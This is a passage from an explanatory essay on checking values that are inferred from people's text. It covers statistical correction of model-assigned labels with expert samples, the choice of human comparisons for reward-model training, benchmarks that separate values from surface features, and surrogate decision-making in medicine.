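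An expert should therefore also read a random sample of the cases on which the models agree, without seeing the models' labels. If she checks 300 and finds no mistakes, the town can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the agreed labels are wrong by her standard. If she finds 30, the error rate is about 10 per cent, give or take 3.5 points, and the town shouldn't treat agreement as proof that a label is correct.

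Nakamura and colleagues found that many cases that divide the models also divide experts, so routing those cases to an expert may not resolve them. When experts disagree about a comment, the town may learn more by rewriting its definition of fairness than by paying another expert to settle the vote.

### Correcting a model's count

Often the town only wants to know what share of the comments expresses fairness. It then doesn't have to find every labeling mistake, as long as it can estimate how much the mistakes change that share.

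*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes the general method. A model labels the whole set, experts label a random sample, and the difference between their labels in the sample corrects the model's count. If a label is 1 when a comment expresses fairness and 0 when it doesn't, then

Corrected rate = model's rate in the whole set + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model applies the label "fairness" to 30 per cent of 10,000 comments. Experts then label a random sample of 400 of those comments.

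| | Experts say fairness | Experts say no fairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says fairness | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model says no fairness | 12 | 268 | 280 |
| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

The model wrongly added fairness 40 times, each contributing −1 to the sum of the differences, and missed it 12 times, each contributing +1. The average difference is (12 − 40)/400 = −0.07, so the corrected rate is 30 − 7 = 23 per cent.

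The margin of error depends on the variance of the differences, which is the share of comments with any mistake minus the square of the average difference, or 52/400 − 0.07² = 0.125. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.77 points. The usual margin for about 95 per cent confidence is two standard errors, or 3.5 points.

The experts could have ignored the model and reported their own 92 out of 400, which is also 23 per cent. Their margin would have been 4.2 points, because a random sample can contain too many comments about fairness by chance. The model's labels help to detect this. If the model had labelled 136 comments in the sample with fairness instead of 120, with the same 40 wrong labels and 12 missed comments, the experts would have counted 108 and reported 27 per cent. The corrected rate would still have been 23 per cent, because the model's rate in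 the whole set would still be 30 per cent.

Without the model, the experts would have to label about 566 comments to get a margin of 3.5 points. Using the model reduces their labelling by a useful amount, though a modest one given that it is right 87 per cent of the time.

With a worse model, the correction can do harm. If the model had wrongly added fairness 64 times and missed it 36 times, the corrected rate would still be 23 per cent, but its margin would be 5.0 points, wider than the experts' own. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

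Corrected rate = λ × model's rate outside the sample + average of (expert label − λ × model label) in the sample

This estimate is essentially the correction above when λ is 1 and uses only the experts' sample when λ is 0. For any fixed weight, it is right on average even if the model is biased, so the program can choose the weight that gives the smallest margin. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.62, which shrinks the margin to about 3.1 points, the same as 740 expert labels would give without a model. At a minute per comment, this saves the town's experts a little under six hours.

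The number of expert labels saved depends on how informative the model's labels are. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of expert labels a study needs, and when the model's labels are uninformative, that number is the same as without a model. Researchers who plan a study as if experts had made all the labels will collect too few expert labels. In the example, anyone who treated the model's 10,000 labels as correct would report 30 per cent, give or take 0.9 points, but that estimate would be 7 points too high.

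### Using the correction to compare groups

A town might also want to know whether tenants mention fairness more often than homeowners. *Design-based supervised learning*, the method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), makes the correction for each comment so that researchers can use the results in such comparisons. For a comment outside the expert sample, the method keeps the model's label. For a comment in the sample, the corrected value is

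Model label + (expert label − model label) / chance of being in the sample

With 400 of 10,000 comments in the sample, each comment had a 0.04 chance of being selected, so the method multiplies every difference between the experts' and the model's labels by 25. If the model wrongly added fairness to a sampled comment, its corrected value is 1 − 25 = −24. That value is meaningless for a single comment, but the average over all 10,000 is again 23 per cent, because each sampled comment also represents 24 others that the experts didn't read.

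This also allows a compromise between routing and random sampling. Suppose the model is uncertain about 2,000 of the comments. The town could sample 200 of these and 200 of the other 8,000. The method would multiply the differences by 10 for the uncertain comments and by 40 for the others, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Every comment needs some chance of selection, including those the model is confident about.

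In tests on 18 text-labelling tasks from the social sciences, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the reference answer about as often as they should. It does not suit researchers who need a correct label for each document, and it is sensitive to mistakes in the expert labels.

### What the experts' sample has to be like

The correction assumes that the comments the expert labels were selected at random, or at least that each comment had a known chance of being selected. If she labels only comments on which the models disagree, she will see an unusually large share of the model's mistakes, and applying the average error from those comments to all 10,000 will overcorrect. Picking comments because they look interesting also violates the assumption.

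The experts also have to label the comments without seeing the model's answers. Schroeder and colleagues found that crowd workers were about twice as likely to choose GPT-4's labels after seeing them. If seeing the model's labels led the experts to accept half of its mistakes (20 of the 40 wrong additions and 6 of the 12 misses), the corrected rate would be 26.5 per cent instead of 23. Its margin would also fall from 3.5 to 2.5 points, because the experts would seem to disagree with the model less. The estimate would therefore look more precise despite being less accurate, and the calculation would not reveal the bias.

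The definition of fairness has to stay the same throughout. If the experts decide after 200 comments that complaints about unequal subsidies count, the labels before and after that decision will reflect different definitions. They should settle such questions on practice comments before they start labeling the sample. The town must also use the same model and instructions for the sample as for the rest of the comments.

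Even when all of this goes well, the 23 per cent is an estimate of how many comments the experts would label with fairness if they read all 10,000, so it reflects any mistakes they make. A second team with a stricter definition might arrive at 15 per cent, also with a small margin of error. The margin accounts for chance in which comments were sampled, but not for the possibility that the experts misunderstood the residents.

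### A guarantee for individual labels

If the town wanted to invite everyone who raised fairness to a meeting, it would need to know which comments the model mislabelled, and a corrected rate doesn't identify them. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) offers a method for this. The town chooses what share of wrong labels it will tolerate, say 5 per cent, and how sure it wants to be of staying within that limit, say 95 per cent. The method then determines which comments the experts have to read.

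The model gives each comment a label and an uncertainty score, and experts label a random sample. The program goes through the comments from the least to the most uncertain. At each point, it uses the sample to estimate the error rate if the town accepted the model's labels so far, and adds a safety margin. When the estimate plus the margin passes 5 per cent, the program stops, and experts label all the remaining comments.

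With the sample of 400, the program would stop at the model's 14th mistake, because 14 out of 400 is 3.5 per cent and the safety margin adds about 1.5 points, which brings the total just over the limit. The number of comments left for the experts depends on where that mistake comes. The model made 52 mistakes in the sample. If its uncertainty scores are useless, the mistakes will be spread evenly, so the 14th will come about a quarter of the way through and the experts will have to label more than 7,000 comments. If most of the mistakes are among the uncertain comments, the 14th might come 80 per cent of the way through, leaving the experts 2,000 to label.

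The guarantee holds in both cases. When a model is confidently wrong, its mistakes turn up early and the program stops sooner, so bad uncertainty scores leave the town's experts with more comments to label. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme example in which a model is always wrong when it is confident and always right when it is unsure. The experts would then have to relabel all the comments that the model had labelled correctly. The researchers suggest reducing this waste by using some expert labels to adjust the uncertainty scores for different groups of comments.

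The guarantee also applies only to the whole set. Five per cent of 10,000 comments is 500, so if only 200 residents mention fairness to future generations, the model could miss every mention and the town would still be within its limit. A town that cares about rare values would have to set a limit for each of them. As with the corrected rate, a label counts as right if it matches what the experts would have chosen.

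### Routing preference judgements in AI training

Companies that train language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. In a common method, people compare two replies and choose the better one, and a *reward model* is trained to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Because human comparisons are expensive, developers often use another language model to make some or all of them.

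In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a way to choose which comparisons people should make. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's judgements of every pair, then looked for pairs where the reward model's scores contradicted GPT-4o's judgement or only weakly supported it. GPT-4o may have misjudged these pairs, since they don't fit the general pattern of its judgements. People judged some of them, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the improved data and repeated the process.

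| Share of pairs matching people's choices | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's judgements alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| With human judgements on 6 to 7% of pairs | 89.6% | 88.0% |

The same number of human judgements on randomly chosen pairs brought only a slight improvement. This fits *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which found that when human judgements are scarce, adaptive selection improves a reward model more than random selection does. In the town's count, a random sample is useful for a different reason. Its 400 labels correct at most 52 of the model's mistakes, but they show how common such mistakes are in the other 9,600 comments. A sample of suspicious comments would correct more mistakes but give a poor estimate of how common they are.

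Choosing the right pairs explained only part of the improvement. Xu and colleagues also counted each human judgement several times in training and left out many doubtful GPT-4o judgements. When they turned off both steps but kept the targeted human judgements, the reward model for chatbot replies reached 75.8 per cent after five rounds. It reached 75.7 per cent with no human judgements and 87.7 per cent with everything turned on. Apparently, a few expert labels can have little effect among thousands of model labels unless the training gives them extra weight.

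The researchers also had people check a sample of the confident pairs, less than 0.1 per cent of the data. A check this small could reveal a serious misunderstanding of what people want but would probably miss a mistake that affects one pair in fifty.

Developers can also vary what they ask people to do. An expert can label a comment from scratch or choose the better of two model labels, though the choice gives less information. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of question, and proves that the method's estimates approach the best possible precision as the data grow. A town that used this method to infer values would have to remember that the better of two labels may still be wrong.

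Routing comparisons by how well they fit the general pattern is riskier when people want different things. In Xu's method, the program reverses GPT-4o's judgement on the pairs that contradict the pattern most strongly, without asking anyone. This is efficient if there is one right answer, but if most people prefer short replies and a minority prefers long ones, a correct record of the minority's preference will look like a mistake. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) therefore chooses comparisons for human review by how much they would improve the training data for several personas with different preferences, and lets a model judge the rest. A town could similarly use a random sample to find the groups whose priorities the model tends to misread, then reserve some of its expert's time for their comments.

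## Testing inferred values against the person, their behaviour and expert judgement

Experts can correct a model's count of the residents' values, but the town also needs to check the experts. It could ask residents whether the inferred values are theirs, watch what they do later, or ask someone with relevant knowledge for a separate judgement. Each of these checks can mislead. The resident who wrote that solar panels pay for themselves in eight years might agree that she values sustainability because it sounds admirable. She might buy panels only because her neighbour found a discount. An energy adviser might call her thrifty because most of his clients are.

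### Asking people whether a description fits

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people react to a language model's account of their values. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, came from the researchers' networks. They chatted with Day, a program built on Claude Sonnet 4 that was instructed to act as a curious friend. The instructions did not mention values. Over an average of 24 days, each participant sent about 159 messages on subjects such as work, food, games and worries. They also answered a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 narrower values.

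In interviews, participants compared AI-written answers to five questions. Two were general, about wealth and about community versus individual freedom, and the other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend. For each question, participants read four answers, all written as if the participant were speaking, and rated each from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing what it was based on.

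| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Views opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People clearly preferred answers based on information about them. But answers based on 19 questionnaire scores did almost as well as those based on weeks of conversation, and with 20 participants the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

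A model also used the chats to fill in the questionnaire on each participant's behalf. Participants then saw two unlabelled charts, one of the model's answers and one of their own. Fifteen thought their own chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some questions. Another, who is Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she would give stronger answers next time. For these two, the model's chart may have been more accurate.

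But reading the model's explanations could also lead people to change their answers. One participant had rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6 for importance. The model's rating was 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it, though the subject had never come up in his chats. He responded, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but his final answer doesn't independently confirm the model's rating, because the explanation influenced it.

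Other participants resisted, including one who laughed at an explanation that used his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues treat this as a finding about people's perceptions, not about the model's accuracy.

### Descriptions that would fit anyone

People also accept descriptions that are too vague to be wrong. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported an experiment in which he gave all his students the same personality description, taken largely from an astrology book. The students believed he had written it for them individually, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. A values profile such as "You care about other people but also need time for yourself" would probably get high ratings for the same reason.

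The answers based on random values partly control for this. They scored close to 3.5, the middle of the scale, and some participants said the answers were general enough to fit any values. A rating of 4.8 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The 1.1 to 1.6 point difference between the chat-based and random answers is a better measure of what the chats contributed.

Even that difference may not be entirely about values. One participant's chat-based answer mentioned national parks and a fear of heights, and another participant recognised her own phrasing. People can recognise themselves in such details even when the answer gets their priorities wrong. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their scale combines an answer's content with its style.

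A stricter control would use profiles of other real people. The researchers would write every profile in the same plain style, remove jobs, hobbies and other identifying details, and show each participant her own profile alongside three from other people of similar age and background. A participant who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. If all 20 participants guessed, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of nine or more correct picks. The researchers should also ask for ratings of all four profiles, because two people with similar values could reasonably confuse their profiles.

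This control would help with other studies too. In Klingefjord's study, 95 per cent of participants felt well represented by a merged values card. That result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many would have said the same about a stranger's card.

A comparison with questionnaire answers can have the same weakness. The model in Yun's study came within one point of the participant's answer 64 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of the time for the freedom to develop one's own ideas. Its quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values but was only 0.01 for this one. Probably almost everyone rated the value highly, so a model could come close by guessing "high" for every participant, without distinguishing those who cared about it most.

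### What people write about doing

A person's behaviour may seem a safer standard than her opinion of her profile, because a persuasive explanation can't change what she did last week. For *Values in Words* (2015), which Liscio and colleagues cited in favour of free text, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 online workers to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The workers also completed Schwartz's original questionnaire.

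The researchers used software to find words that tended to appear together, and identified 16 themes in the essays on values and 27 in the essays on behaviour. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it. The researchers counted a value and a behaviour as linked if one explained at least 1 per cent of the variation in the other, a correlation of only 0.1. The value themes were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, compared with 6 for the questionnaire scores.

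A questionnaire might miss a value that someone expresses in writing. One participant, for example, wrote about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive, and their essay scored 4.76 per cent on the work theme, against an average of 1.10. Their questionnaire score for achievement was close to their own average for all values. But the essay is only about 84 words long, so the high work score comes from just four words.

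The comparison between the two methods is also biased towards free text. The essays had more chances to produce a link because they were coded for 16 themes, while the questionnaire measured ten values. More importantly, each person wrote both essays in the same survey. Someone who tends to write about their children will mention them under values and again under last week's activities. This habit can strengthen the results for the essays but not for the questionnaire.

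Boyd and colleagues then applied the value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users and again found more links between values and behaviours than with questionnaire scores. This time, the values and behaviours came from the same updates. The researchers removed words that appeared in both sets of themes to avoid inflating the links, but near-synonyms remained. For example, the words for faith as a value include "God", "Bible" and "church", while those for religiosity as a behaviour include "Lord", "Jesus" and "pray".

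Neither study included direct observation of participants' behaviour. The online workers' answers to a questionnaire about their recent behaviour closely matched their essays, but those answers were also self-reports. The results show a relationship, usually weak, between what people write about their values and what they write about their lives.

### A dictionary of value words

Ponizovskiy, Ardag, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, argue that themes drawn from a particular set of texts describe those texts well but are hard to apply to others. Their alternative starts from Schwartz's ten values. Experts assigned words to each value, and the researchers kept the 1,068 that tended to occur together in at least two of four large collections of text. A program then counts how often a writer uses the words for each value. It counts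 both positive and negative words, so "safe" and "dangerous" are both treated as references to security.

The researchers compared these counts with people's questionnaire answers, using Boyd's essays and a subset of the Facebook data. The counts for seven of the ten values in the essays, and six on Facebook, correlated with the writer's own score for the same value. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 in the essays and from 0.10 to 0.16 on Facebook. The counts for power, security and conformity did not correlate with the matching scores in either dataset. In the essays, people who wrote more about power or security tended to report valuing self-direction, and references to benevolence correlated more strongly with conformity scores than with benevolence scores.

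Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that social approval explains this pattern. People who care what others think may write about kindness because others approve of it, while those who write openly about power may be independent enough not to mind how it sounds. If this speculative explanation is right, a program that takes references to kindness at face value will sometimes mistake a wish to fit in for valuing kindness.

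The researchers also measured how closely the ranking of a person's ten values in the text matched the ranking in their questionnaire. Because most people have fairly similar priorities, an average profile will resemble almost anyone's. The researchers therefore recalculated the similarity after removing what each profile shared with the average. For comparison, they cite an earlier study in which someone close to each participant filled in the questionnaire for them.

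| Source of the inferred profile | Overall similarity | Similarity beyond the average profile |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, essays | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Dictionary, Facebook updates | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Someone close to the person | 0.80 | 0.66 |

About half of the dictionary's similarity in the essays, and more than two thirds on Facebook, came from resembling people in general. Such a weak signal can still be useful for comparing large groups, where individual errors partly cancel out, but it is poor evidence about any one person. A close friend or relative does much better, although someone that close may share with the person a flattering picture of them.

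### Why actions and values come apart

Behaviour depends on money, habit, opportunity and other people as well as on values, so checking inferred values against it can mislead. A tenant who cares about sustainability cannot put solar panels on her landlord's roof, so a check against panel purchases would count a correct inference from her comments as wrong. The same check would count the inference as right for a homeowner who bought panels purely to save money. One of Yun's participants had rated caring for nature 5 out of 6. She thought the model's rating of 2 was fair because she cared a lot but did little about it. She may have confused how much she valued nature with how often she acted on it.

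A better test would record the inferred values first and then follow several kinds of behaviour, so that one missed opportunity wouldn't decide the result. It would compare people with similar options and include choices where the competing explanations predict different behaviour. For example, an electricity company could offer the resident an ordinary tariff and a renewable one that costs 10 per cent more. Thrift would lead her to choose the ordinary tariff and sustainability the renewable one, whereas either value could lead her to support a solar subsidy.

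### Separating a value from what comes with it

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test for language models on this principle. They give the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. From her past choices, an AI assistant could equally conclude that she values making informed decisions or merely that she likes family doctors.

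In the benchmark, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of an invented user choosing between two AI tools. The chosen tool always has the same value and the same superficial feature. The next question swaps the features, so the model has to predict whether the user will follow the value or the feature.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| In the examples | Avoids harm, formal language (user's choice) | Promotes justice, informal language |
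| In the test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

A model that has learned the value will predict option A in the test question, and one that has learned the writing style will predict option B. The score is the share of test questions in which the model predicts the option that matches the value, so random guessing gives 0.50.

The values come from Schwartz and from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties that can conflict, such as keeping promises and repairing harm. GPT-4o suggested the superficial features, and crowd workers helped select 20 pairs that people would see as matters of taste.

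The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below chance. More examples made almost no difference, and in three of five comparisons the smaller version of a model outscored the larger one. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The models did best on tradition, at 0.51.

The examples are equally compatible with a user who holds the value and one who just likes formal language, so it would be too strong to say that the models got 70 per cent of the questions wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the option with the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and that a perfect overlap between the value and formal language is a worst case. But models with no preference between the two explanations would have scored about 0.50, and these models favoured the superficial one even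 when instructed not to.

We also don't know how well people would find the value from the examples, because none of the three human checks asked them to. In one check, people who were told which value the user preferred predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time. The models also did well when told which values the options embodied, which suggests that they struggled to find the value rather than to apply it. None of the models was released after April 2025, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

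The benchmark's design is more useful than its scores. To apply it to a real person, an analyst would first look for anything in the data that accompanies the supposed value. In the resident's case, low-carbon policies may all have come with lower bills. The analyst would then offer her new choices that separate carbon from cost, such as panels that never pay for themselves or a gas boiler that would halve her bill. The inference method would pass if it predicted her answers. Unlike the benchmark's invented user, she might choose on neither basis, and the analyst would learn that too.

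### Comparing expert readings with patients' answers

An expert can look for alternative explanations that a program might miss, but her interpretation also needs checking. For the Personal Values Dictionary, experts agreed on which words refer to power, security and conformity, yet people who used those words more often did not report valuing these things more. Even when experts correctly identify what a word means, they may misjudge what its use reveals about the writer.

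Medicine offers a more direct test, because doctors and relatives often have to infer what a patient would want when she can no longer say. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, describes the *substituted judgement* standard, which requires these surrogates in the United States to make the decision the patient would have made herself. A daughter who would want every possible treatment must refuse it for her mother if her mother would have refused it.

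Nobody can check a decision made for an unconscious patient against that patient's wishes, so researchers study patients who can still answer. *Substituted judgment* asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want resuscitation in their current health and if they had progressive dementia. It compared their answers with the views of their close relatives and primary care clinicians. Most of the labelling experiments lacked this kind of comparison.

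The 2006 review covered 16 studies of this kind. Pallimed's *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), a blog post about the review, reports that surrogates agreed with patients 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those the law would have appointed by default. Meeker and Jezewski, who reviewed 51 studies of family decisions at the end of life, also found low to moderate accuracy in hypothetical scenarios.

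These surrogates were mainly people who knew the patient, so the figure does not measure the expertise of professionals such as doctors, who know more about what resuscitation involves but less about the patient. The studies also compare choices rather than values. A daughter may know exactly how much her mother values independence and still misjudge whether she would accept a 10 per cent chance of recovery. This may help explain why surrogates so often get treatment decisions wrong even though someone close to a person can reproduce her value profile fairly well. However, the two kinds of study use different measures.

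Statistics might predict an incapacitated patient's treatment choices better than relatives do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler proposed predicting these choices from what similar people say they would want. Bioethicists call such a tool a *patient preference predictor*. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and earlier decisions.

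A predictor could be highly accurate without understanding individual patients. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse resuscitation if they had advanced dementia. An expert who predicts refusal for everyone is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for surrogates, but wrong about all 25 patients who would want it. As with the value profiles, researchers would need to measure how much a prediction improves on the average answer. They should also report accuracy separately for patients with unusual wishes, who are most at risk from wrong predictions.

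The patients' answers aren't a perfect standard either. A healthy person may imagine dementia inaccurately and change her mind when she falls ill. A surrogate who disagrees with her earlier answer might then be closer to her later wishes, but the study would count him as wrong.

### Whether an expert may overrule the person

If people can misreport their own values, an expert might sometimes be justified in disregarding what they say, most clearly when they are mistaken about facts. For example, a resident who has read that wind turbines cause illness may say that health is her main concern in energy policy. An expert who knows that the claim is false could argue that her health is not at stake, and that her answer is little evidence of how she would rank the values that are at stake.

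*Adaptive preferences* are a harder case. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term in 1983 for preferences that people adjust to what they can get. A tenant who has never been able to afford proper heating might say that warmth doesn't matter to her. If the town relies on her answer, it will spend its money on people who have learned to expect more, and she will miss out because of her poverty. An expert who has seen many tenants in the same position might therefore give comfort more weight than she does.

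The argument from autonomy is that the tenant's values are hers to decide. She has to live with the result, and she may have reasons the expert doesn't know about. Perhaps she grew up in a religious community that prized simplicity and has thought hard about what she needs, which an outsider could easily mistake for resignation. The expert could also make his view impossible to refute by treating her agreement as confirmation and attributing any disagreement to misinformation or adaptation. Yun's participant who gave up his rating of national security shows how readily a person can yield to a confident account of himself, even one based on silence.

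One reply to both sides is that they are answering different questions. The first is whether the tenant has accurately described what she values now. This is a question of fact, and she can get it wrong, for example by misreading a questionnaire. An expert can challenge her answer with evidence about her, but evidence about tenants in general is not enough. The second is what she would value with better information or more options, and misinformation and adaptive preferences mostly bear on this question. Neither answer determines who should make the decision. The argument from autonomy addresses that third question, and it doesn't require her to be infallible.

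Medical practice separates these questions to some extent. A doctor who thinks a competent patient has misjudged her priorities can give her the facts and ask her to reconsider, but the patient may still refuse treatment. Shalowitz and colleagues describe how American patients also won the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. Under substituted judgement, a surrogate tries to carry out the patient's decision, even if he thinks it unwise.

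The separation is harder to maintain when a town or an AI system acts on inferred values without consulting anyone. The inference then replaces the person's decision, so whoever controls the method also has authority over the outcome. A town can reduce this problem by showing residents the values it has inferred and letting them object before it acts. It should keep a resident's own account separate from the expert's, so that a correction by one doesn't erase the other's account.

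If the doubt is about facts, the expert can also test it by telling the resident what is known about turbines and health, then asking about her priorities again. Information may not be enough for the tenant, because she already knows that other people have warm homes. The town could pay for her heating for a winter and then ask whether she would give it up. If she wouldn't, that is some evidence that her earlier indifference was an adaptation, though her new preference may also be an adaptation, to having a warm home.
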